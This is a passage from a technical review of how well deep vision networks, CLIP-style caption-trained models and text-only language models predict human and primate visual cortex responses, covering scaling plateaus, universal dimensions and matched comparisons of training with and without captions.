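The networks captured much more of the response to some sets of pictures than to others. In that same anterior region, the label-free networks accounted for 94% of the explainable variance for the rotated objects but only 32% for the 72 inanimate ones. Konkle and Alvarez suspect that the missing part concerns overall shape. In earlier work on the same responses, people's judgements of similarity in shape matched this region better than their judgements of similarity in meaning. Convolutional networks tend to rely on local texture, to which much of high-level visual cortex also responds, so texture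 may account for a large part of what the two have in common.

### Architecture, objective and training images

Most large comparisons use existing pretrained networks. These networks usually differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference explains a gap between two scores. One way to address this is to compare subsets of networks that differ in only one respect.

*What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models*, a 2021 workshop paper, compared how well 72 networks predicted responses in 16 regions of the human visual system. Large differences in architecture had very little effect, but the training task had a clear effect, with networks trained to categorise or to learn without labels doing best. Conwell, Prince and colleagues published a larger comparison in *Nature Communications* in 2024. According to *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026),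 they again found that vastly different architectures could fit the brain about equally well, and that the most consistent influence was a network's "visual diet", the variety of images it was trained on.

That seems to conflict with Konkle and Alvarez, who found that the choice of training images hardly mattered. They trained versions of their label-free network on other object photographs, scenes, faces and mixtures of these. On average, the correlation with the brain data differed by less than 0.044 from the ImageNet version's. The clear exception was a network trained only on faces, which did much worse on the rotated objects.

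Comparing a wider range of training images helps to reconcile the results. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks to vary one factor at a time. Networks trained on ImageNet and on EcoSet, another broad collection of object photographs, improved along similar curves. Networks trained on photographs of places fell below those curves, and training on handwritten digits barely raised the score. Any broad collection of photographs seems to be enough, and differences between broad collections are small. Whether a study finds an effect of training images therefore depends on whether it includes narrow collections.

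The two studies' results still differ on scenes, since training on scenes barely reduced how well Konkle and Alvarez's network predicted brain responses. One possible reason is that Gokce and Schrimpf trained theirs to name the type of place. Such a network can discard details of objects that don't help to identify the place, but those details are more useful to a network that has to tell individual photographs apart.

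Architecture matters most when training is short. Gokce and Schrimpf found that fully convolutional networks such as ResNets predicted monkey visual cortex fairly well before any training. Vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and learn how to combine them, started much lower and needed many more photographs. With enough training, the architectures reached similar scores. The convolutional design apparently builds in some structure that a transformer has to learn.

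Part of a trained convolutional network's score therefore doesn't come from training. Konkle and Alvarez found this in people too. In V1 to V3, untrained networks were competitive with trained ones, while in anterior occipitotemporal cortex the trained ones were clearly better. Claims about what a network has learned are better supported in high-level visual cortex, but they need an untrained network for comparison in both early and high-level areas.

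### The dimensions that most networks learn

If networks with different designs predict the brain about equally well, they may do so through features they all share. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, tested this idea. They first discarded information about position by keeping only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the image. They then used PCA to split each layer's responses into principal components, or dimensions, and measured two properties of each.

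The first is universality, the extent to which other networks contain the same dimension. For a dimension d and m other networks,

universality(d) = median(r(d,1), r(d,2), …, r(d,m))

where r(d,i) comes from a ridge regression that predicts the dimension's values from all the sampled layers of network i. It is the correlation between predicted and actual values on photographs left out of the fitting. A dimension that every other network contains scores near 1, and one found in a single network scores near 0. The median keeps a few unusually similar or dissimilar networks from dominating the result.

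The second property is brain similarity, for which Chen and Bonner replaced the other networks with the visual cortex of n people:

brain similarity(d) = mean(r(d,1), r(d,2), …, r(d,n))

Here r(d,j) is how accurately person j's voxels predict dimension d. The brain data were the eight NSD participants' responses to 872 photographs that all of them had seen at least once.

This regression predicts the network's dimensions from brain responses, the reverse of an encoding model, so unlike an encoding score it can show how much of the network the brain shares. Chen and Bonner examined more than 200,000 dimensions and found that most scored near zero on both measures, meaning that other networks did not have them and the voxels did not predict them. Some may still exist in the brain at a scale too fine for fMRI to detect.

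A small group of dimensions scored high on both universality and brain similarity. Chen and Bonner repeated the analysis on networks that differed only in their random starting weights, on networks with different architectures, and on networks with one architecture but different training tasks. The table shows Spearman correlations between the two measures.

| Networks compared | Number of networks | Dimensions | Correlation | Correlation with component rank controlled |
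|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different starting weights | 20 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Different architectures | 19 | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Different training tasks | 9 | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Untrained | 20 | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The last column gives the correlation after controlling for PCA rank. PCA ranks components by how much they vary across photographs, and a component that varies a lot is often easier to predict from almost anything, including another network or a brain, which could by itself make the two measures rise together. Controlling for rank cut the correlation by more than a third in one trained set and by about half in the other two, so variance accounts for a good part of the relationship. The remaining correlation was statistically significant in every set.

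Training adds dimensions that the visual cortex shares much more strongly than those in untrained networks. In trained networks, brain similarity rose steeply at the top of the universality range. In untrained networks, it rose slowly with universality and stayed low even for the most universal dimensions. Random filters produce some common dimensions, such as broad gradients of light and dark, because all the networks receive the same photographs. The untrained networks have the highest Spearman correlation between universality and brain similarity, but this is compatible with the strongly shared dimensions being learned, because a Spearman correlation ignores how steep a relationship is.

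Some of these shared features are surprisingly abstract. Chen and Bonner took the 100 most universal dimensions from the second-to-last layer of the networks trained on different tasks. In these dimensions, images of people, sports, animals and food formed separate groups. None of these networks had learned from sentences, but the similarities between images correlated at 0.37 with the similarities between embeddings of their human-written captions. The correlation was zero for the 100 least universal dimensions and 0.05 for the universal dimensions of untrained networks.

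Chen and Bonner also reduced each network to its ten or even five most universal dimensions and compared it with visual cortex by RSA. For all three sets of trained networks, the scores stayed the same or rose slightly. Fewer than ten dimensions can therefore account for nearly all of a network's similarity to the brain as measured by RSA. But RSA favours dimensions that vary a lot, as universal ones mostly do. An encoding model can also use weaker dimensions, so the result does not show that ten would be enough for a full encoding score. *Representation Biases* (2026) warns that networks represent some features more strongly than others for reasons such as simplicity or frequency in the training data, and that this can distort comparisons with brains.

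A follow-up study makes it less likely that universality only reflects variance. Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, analysed 162 networks, including some trained with captions, using 22,248 photographs of objects. Instead of using PCA, they split each network's table of image similarities into 50 dimensions with no negative values, which makes the dimensions easier to interpret. A dimension's universality was almost unrelated to how much it contributed to the network's similarities (a correlation of 0.08), but the more universal half of each network's dimensions predicted monkey IT better than the other half.

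Mahner and colleagues also asked people to look at the images that scored highest on a dimension and say what they had in common. People found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal ones. They described 80% of the most universal dimensions as grouping images by meaning or by a mixture of meaning and appearance. The photographs came from a collection organised by object category, and the activations came from each network's second-to-last layer. Both choices favour semantic dimensions. Even so, interpretable visual dimensions were no more common among universal dimensions than among network-specific ones.

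Neither study found that a single design choice explains which dimensions become universal. In Mahner and colleagues' controlled comparisons, architecture, the amount of training data and the addition of captions had no statistically significant effect, though some groups contained only a few networks. But among 25 networks with the same architecture and training images but different visual tasks, those trained to classify objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise.

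### What a score says about one network

These findings change how to interpret a high encoding score. Suppose a network trained with a new objective predicts high-level visual cortex well. If most well-trained networks acquire the same brain-like dimensions, the score mainly shows that this network has acquired them too. It doesn't show that the objective is responsible, because a ResNet trained in the ordinary way might have done as well.

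Dimensions that the brain shares with only one kind of network would be the best evidence for that network's objective or architecture, but Chen and Bonner found very few. Consistent with this, *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that whole networks that fit visual cortex better also resemble one another more. As brain-prediction scores rise, they may therefore become less useful for telling networks apart.

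What a network predicts beyond its competitors is more informative than its score alone. A researcher could use variance partitioning to test whether a new network explains any variance in brain responses that a standard one does not, or compare its score with those of many networks that differ only in their training objective. Without such a baseline, the score is better evidence about trained vision networks in general than about that particular network.

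Chen and Bonner found that the networks within each set still had different RSA scores, and that many dimensions were only moderately universal and moderately brain-like. They do not claim that all networks are the same. A dimension's universality also depends on which networks are compared. If every network in a set learned to count red pixels, that dimension would be universal but useless. Most of the networks had learned from similar photographs, although a preliminary analysis of networks trained separately on objects, scenes, faces and places gave similar results.

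### Do larger and more capable networks score better?

In 2014, improving a network's object recognition seemed to reliably improve its fit to the brain. Gokce and Schrimpf tested how far this relationship holds by varying the size of their networks and the number of training photographs, from one per category to the full collection. They measured neural fit with linear regression on recordings from monkey V1, V2, V4 and IT. For behavioural fit, they checked whether a classifier applied to the network's activations confused the same objects that primates confuse. They divided both scores by the highest value the data allowed.

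The curves they fitted to the results have different limits:

neural fit = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

behavioural fit = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

C is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ arithmetic operations. As C grows, the last term in each formula shrinks towards zero, so neural fit levels off at 0.48 while behavioural fit continues towards 1. Between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations, the neural curve rises from about 0.39 to 0.44 and the behavioural curve from about 0.30 to 0.47. The perfect behavioural score is an extrapolation, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold outside the range they tested.

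Different internal features can lead to the same mistakes. A network might confuse a car with a boat as often as a monkey does and still organise most other properties of the images differently.

Adding training photographs helped more than adding units. Gokce and Schrimpf estimated that, for the best average of neural and behavioural scores, the number of training samples should grow roughly as C^0.7 and the number of weights as C^0.3, where C is training compute. Scale improved the fit to IT more than the fit to V1. The fit also levelled off for a method trained without labels, so the plateau is not specific to training on labels.

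*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) extended the work to eight datasets. These included electrode recordings from monkeys, as well as human fMRI (including NSD), MEG and EEG, which measures voltages on the scalp. Neural fit levelled off in every type of recording. Large networks as different as CLIP and DINOv3, which learns from images alone, reached comparable scores.

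Some of the shortfall at the plateau comes from poorly estimated mapping weights, so the plateau's height is not a fixed limit on what the networks contain. Gokce and colleagues found that the largest gains came from fitting the mapping with more brain data, and these gains had not levelled off. But when they also trained networks on brain responses, fit improved moderately on most datasets, and the improvement carried over to other datasets. Networks trained on images alone evidently lack some features that visual cortex responds to, or represent them in a less accessible form.

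### A positive correlation and a plateau

Shen, Zhao and colleagues seem to reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025). They compared 594 vision networks and 36 text-only language models with NSD, giving the vision networks the photographs and the language models the captions. Brain fit correlated with ImageNet accuracy among the vision networks (0.53) and with a combined score on reasoning and knowledge tests among the language models (0.89).

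Their measure was centered kernel alignment (CKA), which, like RSA, fits no weights, so it is not an encoding score. The two correlations are also hard to compare because they involve different tests of ability and very different numbers of models. The language models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and a wide range of ability tends to produce a high correlation.

Larger models are usually more capable, so size could explain part of the relationship between capability and brain fit. In *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, the version of the study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, the correlations fell to 0.31 for vision and 0.54 for language after the researchers controlled for model size. Shen and colleagues conclude that capability matters and parameter count does not. The remaining correlations support a role for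 capability, but a modest one for vision, where accuracy explains about 10% of the variance in brain fit that size does not.

A strong correlation across all networks doesn't rule out a plateau among the best ones. If six hypothetical networks had accuracies of 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% and brain scores of 0.30, 0.38, 0.43, 0.45, 0.46 and 0.46, the correlation would be 0.90, even though going from 70% to 90% accuracy adds only 0.01. A study with many weak and middling networks will therefore find a strong correlation, while one restricted to the best networks may find none. Shen and colleagues' data are compatible with this, since a curve with diminishing returns fitted the language models slightly better than a straight line.

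Shen and colleagues also tracked a few networks during training and found that brain fit rose before task performance did. Earlier brain fit helped forecast later performance in nine of ten tests, while earlier performance helped forecast later brain fit in three of ten. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards higher ability. A simpler possibility is that general features such as edges and textures form early and raise the brain score before the network has learned to use them for its task.

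### Accurate networks that fit IT worse

Among the most accurate networks, higher accuracy may even go with worse predictions of neural responses. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, tested 135 networks on recordings from IT in two monkeys. A network with 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons no better than one with 74.3%, and the best achievable neural score fell as accuracy rose. Transformers, extra training data and label-free learning did not change the pattern. For the recordings used by Brain-Score, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, place the turning point at about 70% accuracy. Accuracy and the size of the training dataset predicted neural fit among networks below that point, but no design choice they examined predicted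 it among networks above.

The decline is less certain than the plateau. The 2023 recordings came from 95 neurons in areas that respond strongly to faces, and each monkey saw only 14 images, though at many positions. The downward trend also describes the best-fitting networks at each level of accuracy, not the average network. When Gokce and colleagues tested networks from the same public library on their eight datasets, the scores leveled off.

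The 2023 recordings offer a clue about which features differ. The monkeys looked at a different point in the picture each time, so Linsley and colleagues could map which parts of the picture made each neuron respond. The neurons responded strongly to faces, to other objects and to surroundings associated with faces. In highly accurate networks, the units that best fitted the neurons often responded to the background instead. Certain objects tend to appear in certain places, so backgrounds can help a network name the object in a photograph. Training for accuracy can therefore reward features that IT does not emphasise.

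To test this, Linsley and colleagues trained six networks to name objects while penalising them for relying on different parts of the image than people do. The penalty was based on maps in which people had marked the regions they found useful for recognising each object. These networks predicted the IT neurons significantly better than the best of the original 135. They used standard architectures and ImageNet photographs, so neither had prevented a closer match. The improvement came from the added guidance about which parts of the image to use, and the training included no brain data.

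## Does training on captions make a vision network predict the brain better?

Captions are a form of human guidance, like the maps that Linsley and colleagues used in training, because someone who writes "a dog catches a frisbee" has chosen what to mention and what to leave out. CLIP learned from captions and predicts responses in human high-level visual cortex very well, but it also learned from hundreds of times more photographs than most older networks did. When researchers compare networks trained on the same photographs, most of CLIP's advantage disappears, and in some studies all of it does.

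### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP's two encoders learn together. At each training step, the image encoder turns a batch of photographs into embeddings x₁, x₂ and so on, and the text encoder turns their captions into embeddings y₁, y₂ and so on. Training adjusts the weights of both encoders to reduce a loss, which *EEG-CLIP*, an application of the method to brain recordings, gives as

L = Σᵢ −log[ exp(sim(xᵢ, yᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(xᵢ, yⱼ)/τ) ]

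Here sim measures similarity. CLIP uses the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. The temperature τ is a small positive number, and a smaller τ magnifies differences in similarity. The fraction is the share of the total that goes to a photograph's own caption, so the loss approaches zero as every share approaches 1. CLIP adds a second term with photographs and captions swapped, so that each caption has to match its own photograph.

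Suppose a batch contains three photographs and τ is 0.1.

| Photograph | Similarity to "a dog catches a frisbee" | Similarity to "a dog sleeps on a sofa" | Similarity to "a bowl of fruit" | Share for own caption | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with frisbee | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Dog on sofa | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Fruit | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

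For the dog with the frisbee, the three exponentials are 20.1, 12.2 and 1.6, so its own caption gets 20.1/33.9, or 0.59. Lowering the similarity to the sofa caption by 0.15 would cut this photograph's loss from 0.52 to 0.20, while lowering the similarity to the fruit caption by the same amount would cut it only to 0.49. Training therefore most strongly favors features that separate captions that might be confused. A feature for "dog" doesn't distinguish the first two captions, but a feature that separates catching from sleeping would, as would one that separates lawns from sofas.

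SimCLR, a common method for training vision-only networks, uses nearly the same loss as CLIP but replaces the caption with a second altered copy of the photograph. If two photographs show different dogs catching frisbees, SimCLR training pushes their representations apart, while CLIP training pulls them together because their captions are nearly identical. Training on captions could therefore add features for actions, relations between objects, printed words and fine distinctions between categories, as far as people mention them. It also does less to preserve details that people leave out.

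### CLIP against older networks

The best-known comparison is by Wang, Kay and colleagues (2023), in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They fitted encoding models to NSD and found that a ResNet-50 trained as CLIP's image encoder predicted high-level visual cortex better than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels. The CLIP-trained network also did better than BERT, which received the captions instead of the photographs. The CLIP features explained up to 79% of the variance in single voxels, although a typical NSD voxel is far too noisy for any model to explain that much.

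Newer networks have given similar results. In *Brain Mapping with Dense Features* (2024), CLIP and the closely related SigLIP predicted NSD responses better than DINO, a vision-only network trained without labels.

The networks in these comparisons differ in more than captions. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet, while ImageNet has about 1.3 million photographs. Counting repeated passes through the data, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Data or Language Supervision* that CLIP processed 12.8 billion images during training and DINO 384 million. CLIP's images are also more varied than ImageNet's, which were collected to fill a fixed list of 1,000 categories. CLIP's higher score could come from the captions, the number of images, their variety or the longer training.

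Using the same architecture for every network removes only one of the differences between them. Bavaresco and colleagues tested three versions of ResNet-50, trained without labels, with ImageNet labels and with captions. The version trained on captions still learned from different photographs than the other two.

More data and captions do not guarantee a better fit either. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* used networks of the same architecture, trained on different image collections, to predict the responses of neurons in primate visual cortex. Training on ImageNet gave significantly better predictions than training on CLIP's 400 million image-caption pairs, and better predictions than training on 3.5 billion Instagram images. CLIP's raw advantage may therefore depend on which brain data and test images a study uses.

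### The same photographs with and without captions

A better test compares networks that differ only in whether they learned from captions. Researchers at Meta released such a set, called SLIP. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* describes it as vision transformers of three sizes, each trained in three ways on YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned photographs. One version of each size learned from the images alone using SimCLR, one learned from images paired with captions using CLIP's method, and one used both methods at once.

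Comparing the combined version with SimCLR shows what captions add to learning from images. CLIP replaces SimCLR's image task with captions, so if the two tie, the captions may still have helped, with the gain offset by an equal loss from dropping the image task.

Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Assessment of CLIP-Style Language-Aligned Vision Models*, used the SLIP networks to predict fMRI responses in the human visual system. With architecture and photographs held constant, they found no evidence that training on captions improved these predictions. Captions did clearly improve the networks' predictions of how people rated the feelings that images evoked. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* also found that networks trained with captions predicted such ratings better than SimCLR did. Captions therefore changed the networks' features in a way that mattered for predicting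 human judgements, but the change did not detectably improve predictions of brain responses.

Conwell's group reached the same conclusion in a larger 2024 study of 224 networks, *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*. When other factors were constant, networks trained on images alone and networks trained on images with captions predicted brain responses nearly equally well. The study also found that networks with similar scores had clearly different representations, and it suggests that the standard methods for linking networks to brains may be too flexible to detect these differences.

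Even when the networks are not matched, training on captions can give no average advantage. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell and colleagues compared 13 vision-only networks with 10 language-supervised ones, including CLIP and SLIP networks. Both groups had a mean encoding score of 0.365 in human high-level visual cortex. In early visual cortex, the means were 0.335 for the vision-only networks and 0.333 for the language-supervised ones.

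### Why the matched comparisons disagree

Wang and colleagues also compared networks trained on the same photographs but reached a different conclusion. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models* that this comparison used a CLIP-style network and a vision-only one, both trained on YFCC15M. The advantage of the network trained with captions shrank but did not disappear, and it remained mainly in the extrastriate body area and the fusiform face area, in both hemispheres.

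Different sets of networks are unlikely to explain the conflict. Wang and colleagues' published code, *clip2brain*, directs users to the SLIP collection for the comparison networks, the same collection Conwell's group used. The scoring method is also an unlikely explanation, since the 2024 study used both encoding regressions and RSA and still concluded that the two kinds of training were nearly equal.

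The choice of region is a better explanation. If captions raised the encoding score by 0.03 in face and body areas, and these areas contained a tenth of a study's voxels, the average over all voxels would rise by only 0.003. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, the 95% confidence interval around each group's mean was about 0.06 wide, so a gain of that size would be too small to detect. A map of single voxels could still show the gain in face and body areas. Conwell and colleagues themselves mention the earlier advantage of language-supervised networks in the extrastriate body area, and point out that this area carries information about how bodies and objects are arranged. Chen and colleagues suggest that the remaining effect in Wang's study may reflect interactions between people in the photographs. Captions often describe such interactions, so training on them could plausibly help here.

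Intracranial recordings also suggest that any gain is local. In *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024), Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues recorded from 1,090 electrodes in seven young people with epilepsy while they watched films. They compared the image encoders of the combined SLIP network and its SimCLR counterpart. The combined network predicted responses around cuts between scenes significantly better at 73 electrodes, where its correlation was higher by an average of 0.024. Around the onsets of spoken words, it did significantly better at 218 electrodes, by an average of 0.046. It predicted responses better in both tests at only 28 electrodes, or 2.6% of the total.

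The largest cluster of such sites lay around the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, outside the visual areas that most NSD studies examine. The participants also heard the dialogue, which is related to what is on the screen, so caption-like features of a frame may have predicted responses to the speech. The larger gain around spoken words fits that explanation. These results support the idea that training on captions improves prediction at some sites in the brain, but they are weak evidence that visual cortex shares the features that captions add.

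It is also possible that captions help much more with 400 million photographs than with 15 million. The title of Wang and colleagues' paper credits language supervision "with a large and diverse dataset". Networks trained on YFCC15M cannot test whether the larger dataset matters. Gokce and colleagues found that CLIP and the vision-only DINOv3 reached comparable scores, which is some evidence against the possibility, though the two networks were trained on different data.

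### What captions change inside the network

Liu and colleagues directly examined what captions add, though without brain data. They trained CLIP and DINO from scratch with the same vision transformer architecture, the same 10 million images and the same number of passes. Linear probes fitted to the two models were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO.

The networks differed more on fine distinctions. CLIP's features identified the model of a car correctly in 74.7% of cases and DINO's in 54.1%. For bird species, the figures were 52.3% and 43.0%. For flowers, DINO was slightly ahead, with 80.7% to CLIP's 78.7%. Captions evidently don't help with every fine distinction, and they may help most where people tend to write the specific name, as car sellers usually do.

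To see how the embeddings differed, Liu and colleagues searched for pairs of images whose embeddings were very similar in one network (above 0.8) but not in the other (below 0.5). Pairs that were similar only in CLIP tended to show the same kind of object or contain the same printed text, even in different styles. Pairs that were similar only in DINO tended to share colours or visual style. Selecting extreme pairs helps show how two networks differ, but it exaggerates how much they differ on ordinary images.

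CLIP's advantage with text also appeared when Liu and colleagues connected each image encoder to a language model that answers questions about pictures. The system answered 47.5% of questions about printed text correctly with CLIP's encoder and 40.0% with DINO's. On questions that required reasoning about a picture, the two scored about equally (41.2% and 41.5%). Replacing CLIP's text encoder with a large pretrained language model did not improve the results, so more knowledge of language in the text encoder did not produce better visual features.

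These findings suggest why training on captions can change a network without raising its score on NSD. Car models and printed words probably explain little of the variation in brain responses to everyday photographs, and both networks separate the broad categories that explain much of it. If so, the tie between matched networks mostly reflects the features that dominate NSD, not everything the networks learned. Matched networks might not tie on pictures that vary in printed text or fine categories.

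### Four datasets and one more matched pair

Chen and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of language differently, by looking for the part of the brain's response that CLIP fits and other networks do not. They compared CLIP's image encoder with a ResNet trained on ImageNet labels and with MoCo, trained on ImageNet without labels. All three used the ResNet-50 architecture, but CLIP was trained on its usual 400 million image-caption pairs.

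They used RSA on four sets of fMRI data:

- 26 hearing people named pictures of 95 objects aloud.
- 32 people who had been deaf since birth or early childhood named the same pictures in sign language.
- 33 people saw grey pictures of 14 fruits and vegetables and judged whether each was typically red.
- Three people viewed photographs of 720 kinds of object and pressed a button when an artificial image appeared.

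The networks' similarity tables were themselves correlated, so Chen and colleagues used partial correlations to remove what CLIP shared with the other two. With only one other network, the formula is

r(CB·M) = (r(CB) − r(CM) r(MB)) / √[(1 − r(CM)²)(1 − r(MB)²)]

where C, M and B stand for the tables from CLIP, MoCo and the brain. If CLIP's table correlates at 0.20 with the brain's and at 0.50 with MoCo's, and MoCo's correlates at 0.15 with the brain's, the correlation specific to CLIP is 0.15.

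In all four datasets, CLIP predicted part of the brain response that the other networks did not. In the naming tasks, this advantage was in object-responsive regions of the left hemisphere and was similar for hearing and deaf participants, so it does not depend on experience with speech. It also leaned left in the fruit and vegetable task. On Chen and colleagues' index, which runs from −1 (entirely right) to 1 (entirely left), the group values for these three datasets were between 0.64 and 0.68. Most people's language areas are mainly on the left, so this lean looks like a sign that language is involved. The label-trained ResNet's advantage over MoCo showed no consistent lean.

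Some details fit that interpretation less well. None of the three people who viewed the 720 objects showed a leftward advantage. For the fruits and vegetables, the effect appeared at the left occipital pole, the very back of the brain, where early visual cortex lies. An effect of sentence-level meaning would more likely appear further forward. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the location and size of the effect varied across datasets, and attribute this to the different pictures and tasks.

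They also repeated the analysis with CLIP and SimCLR networks both trained on YFCC15M. The naming datasets no longer showed any significant advantage for CLIP, and the effect for fruits and vegetables moved to the right occipital pole. Only the three people who had viewed 720 objects still showed a clear advantage, on both sides of the brain, and the effect no longer favored the left hemisphere. Chen and colleagues object that the smaller dataset handicaps CLIP, whose accuracy at naming ImageNet objects without further training fell from 76.2% to 40.4%. That is a fair point about CLIP's potential, but it also means the result most suggestive of language comes from networks with very unequal training data.

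### When the connection to language areas is damaged

Chen and colleagues' main evidence comes from 33 patients whose strokes had happened at least three months earlier. The strokes had caused no major damage to the visual areas under study but had, to varying degrees, damaged the nerve fibres between those areas and language areas. The patients did the fruit and vegetable task in the scanner and answered 90% of the questions correctly, about the same as healthy participants.

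The researchers estimated the condition of these fibres with another type of MRI scan, which measures how water diffuses through them. In intact fibres, water moves mostly along one direction. They traced the connections from visual cortex to six language areas in healthy people and measured the same connections in each patient. They then tested whether the condition of these connections was related to how well the three networks fitted the patient's visual responses, controlling for the total volume of damage.

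The relation was significant for one connection, to the left angular gyrus, an area that helps combine meanings. Patients in whom this connection was more intact had visual responses that fitted CLIP better (a partial correlation of 0.41) and MoCo worse (−0.51). The equivalent connection to the right angular gyrus showed no such relation. MoCo's better fit in patients with more damage remained after the researchers controlled for a model of simple image statistics, so those statistics don't fully explain it.

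This evidence is stronger than another comparison of scores in healthy people would be. The networks were the same for every patient, so differences in their training data cannot by themselves explain why the fit varied between patients. Poorer recordings from badly injured brains would probably have lowered the fit of all the networks, but MoCo's rose. The result suggests that responses in visual cortex depend partly on input from the left angular gyrus or its surroundings, and that CLIP's features match that part of the response better than MoCo's do.

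This result does not show that CLIP acquired those features from captions. If the input carries information about what objects mean and how they go together, a network might learn similar features from 400 million varied photographs without any text. The relevant test is the matched pair, CLIP and SimCLR, where CLIP's advantage still correlated with the condition of the left connection, at 0.34. The p-value was 0.028 in a one-tailed test, which counts only a relation in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.056. The correlation for the right connection was 0.18. With 33 patients, each correlation has a sampling error of nearly 0.2, so the difference between the two sides could easily be chance.

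The original result also needs replication. Chen and colleagues tested six connections without correcting for multiple tests. The regression for the left angular gyrus had a p-value of 0.020, which is above the threshold of 0.008 obtained by dividing the usual 0.05 by six. Each similarity table contains only 91 pairs because there were fourteen pictures. The networks also received coloured versions of the pictures because they recognised the grey ones poorly, whereas the patients had to recall the colours. The patients may have done this partly in words, so the task itself may have increased the influence of language areas.

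Chen and colleagues propose two explanations for the change in fit. Language areas may influence visual responses while a person looks at a picture, or visual cortex may have reorganised after the stroke. If the first explanation is right, part of CLIP's match with visual cortex comes from signals sent by language areas rather than by the eyes.

Liu and colleagues call for vision-only networks trained on as much data as CLIP. They cite a 2025 study in which Fan and colleagues trained both DINO and CLIP at a much larger scale, with up to 7 billion parameters and 8 billion training examples. Applying the patient analysis to a DINO and a CLIP network of that size, trained on the same images, would show whether the relation with the left angular gyrus requires captions, without scanning anyone again.

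## Why can a text-only language model predict responses to pictures?

Researchers can show a person in a scanner a photograph, give a text-only language model a written description of it, and use the model's embedding of that description to predict the person's brain response. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell and colleagues found a mean encoding score of 0.332 for 16 language models in human high-level visual cortex, compared with 0.365 for vision-only networks. The best-supported explanation is that a caption names much of what high-level visual cortex responds to, and a good language model gives similar embeddings to descriptions of similar scenes. This doesn't require the model to represent how things look, or visual cortex to represent sentences.

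### How the picture reaches the model

The language model receives a caption written by someone who looked at the photograph, such as "A train coming down the tracks in the country", a COCO caption that Bavaresco and colleagues reproduce. The participant never sees this caption. It is the model's only information about that particular photograph, so two photographs with the same caption get the same embedding and the same predicted response, however different they look. The model can add general knowledge from its training text, such as that trains in the country tend to pass fields. The score therefore depends on both the caption and the model. To separate their contributions, researchers have to change one while keeping the other fixed.

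The model's general knowledge matters because it determines which photographs count as similar. Suppose a researcher describes three photographs only by whether they contain a dog, a cat or a bus, as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Every pair is then equally dissimilar. A language model gives "dog" and "cat" more similar embeddings than "dog" and "bus", because people write about dogs and cats in similar ways. High-level visual cortex also responds more similarly to two animals than to an animal and a vehicle, so the embeddings match its responses better than the ones and zeros do. The embeddings also help an encoding model handle rare words. If few training captions mention spaniels, weights fitted to responses to other dogs still give a reasonable prediction.

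Conwell and colleagues found that language models predicted responses in early visual cortex less well than vision-only networks did, with a mean score of 0.178 against 0.335. If language models did well elsewhere only because long lists of numbers can fit almost anything, they should do well in early visual cortex too. Their score there is probably above zero because some words go with visual properties, as "beach" does with a long horizontal edge.

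### Whole captions against lists of words

Doerig and colleagues kept the photographs and brain responses the same and varied the text. They used RSA to compare each version of the text with early visual cortex and with three parts of high-level visual cortex: ventral (on the underside of the brain), lateral (on the outer side) and parietal (towards the top). The main model was MPNet.

| Replacement for the full captions | Match with the brain, compared with full captions |
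|---|---|
| Ones and zeros for the COCO object categories present | Lower in all four regions |
| Names of those categories, embedded together by MPNet | Lower in all four regions |
| All nouns from the captions, embedded together by MPNet | Lower in high-level regions, no significant difference in early visual cortex |
| All verbs from the captions, embedded together by MPNet | Lower in all four regions |
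| Every caption word embedded separately, then averaged | Lower in all four regions |

The noun test is stricter than the category tests because caption nouns include places and other things outside COCO's list of categories. Adjectives, adverbs and prepositions matched the brain very poorly on their own. Doerig and colleagues computed the word averages with MPNet and two older word-embedding methods, fastText and GloVe, and the full captions matched the brain better than all three averages.

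They interpret these results as evidence that MPNet combines information across the words of a caption. That seems right, but the combination hardly depends on grammar. When they scrambled the words, the new embeddings correlated at 0.91 with the originals and matched the brain about as well. Words can affect one another's meaning in any order. "Bat" suggests something different beside "pitcher" than beside "cave". The results may also partly reflect how much weight each word gets. Averaging gives "a" and "on" as much weight as "train", while a model that processes the whole caption can give them less.

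The scrambling result reflects MPNet and these captions more than visual cortex. Doerig and colleagues point out that the model may recover the meaning of "road a dirt car driving is a on", because cars drive on roads, not the reverse. Word order matters more for distinguishing "a dog chases a man" from "a man chases a dog", but few everyday photographs have a counterpart with the roles swapped.

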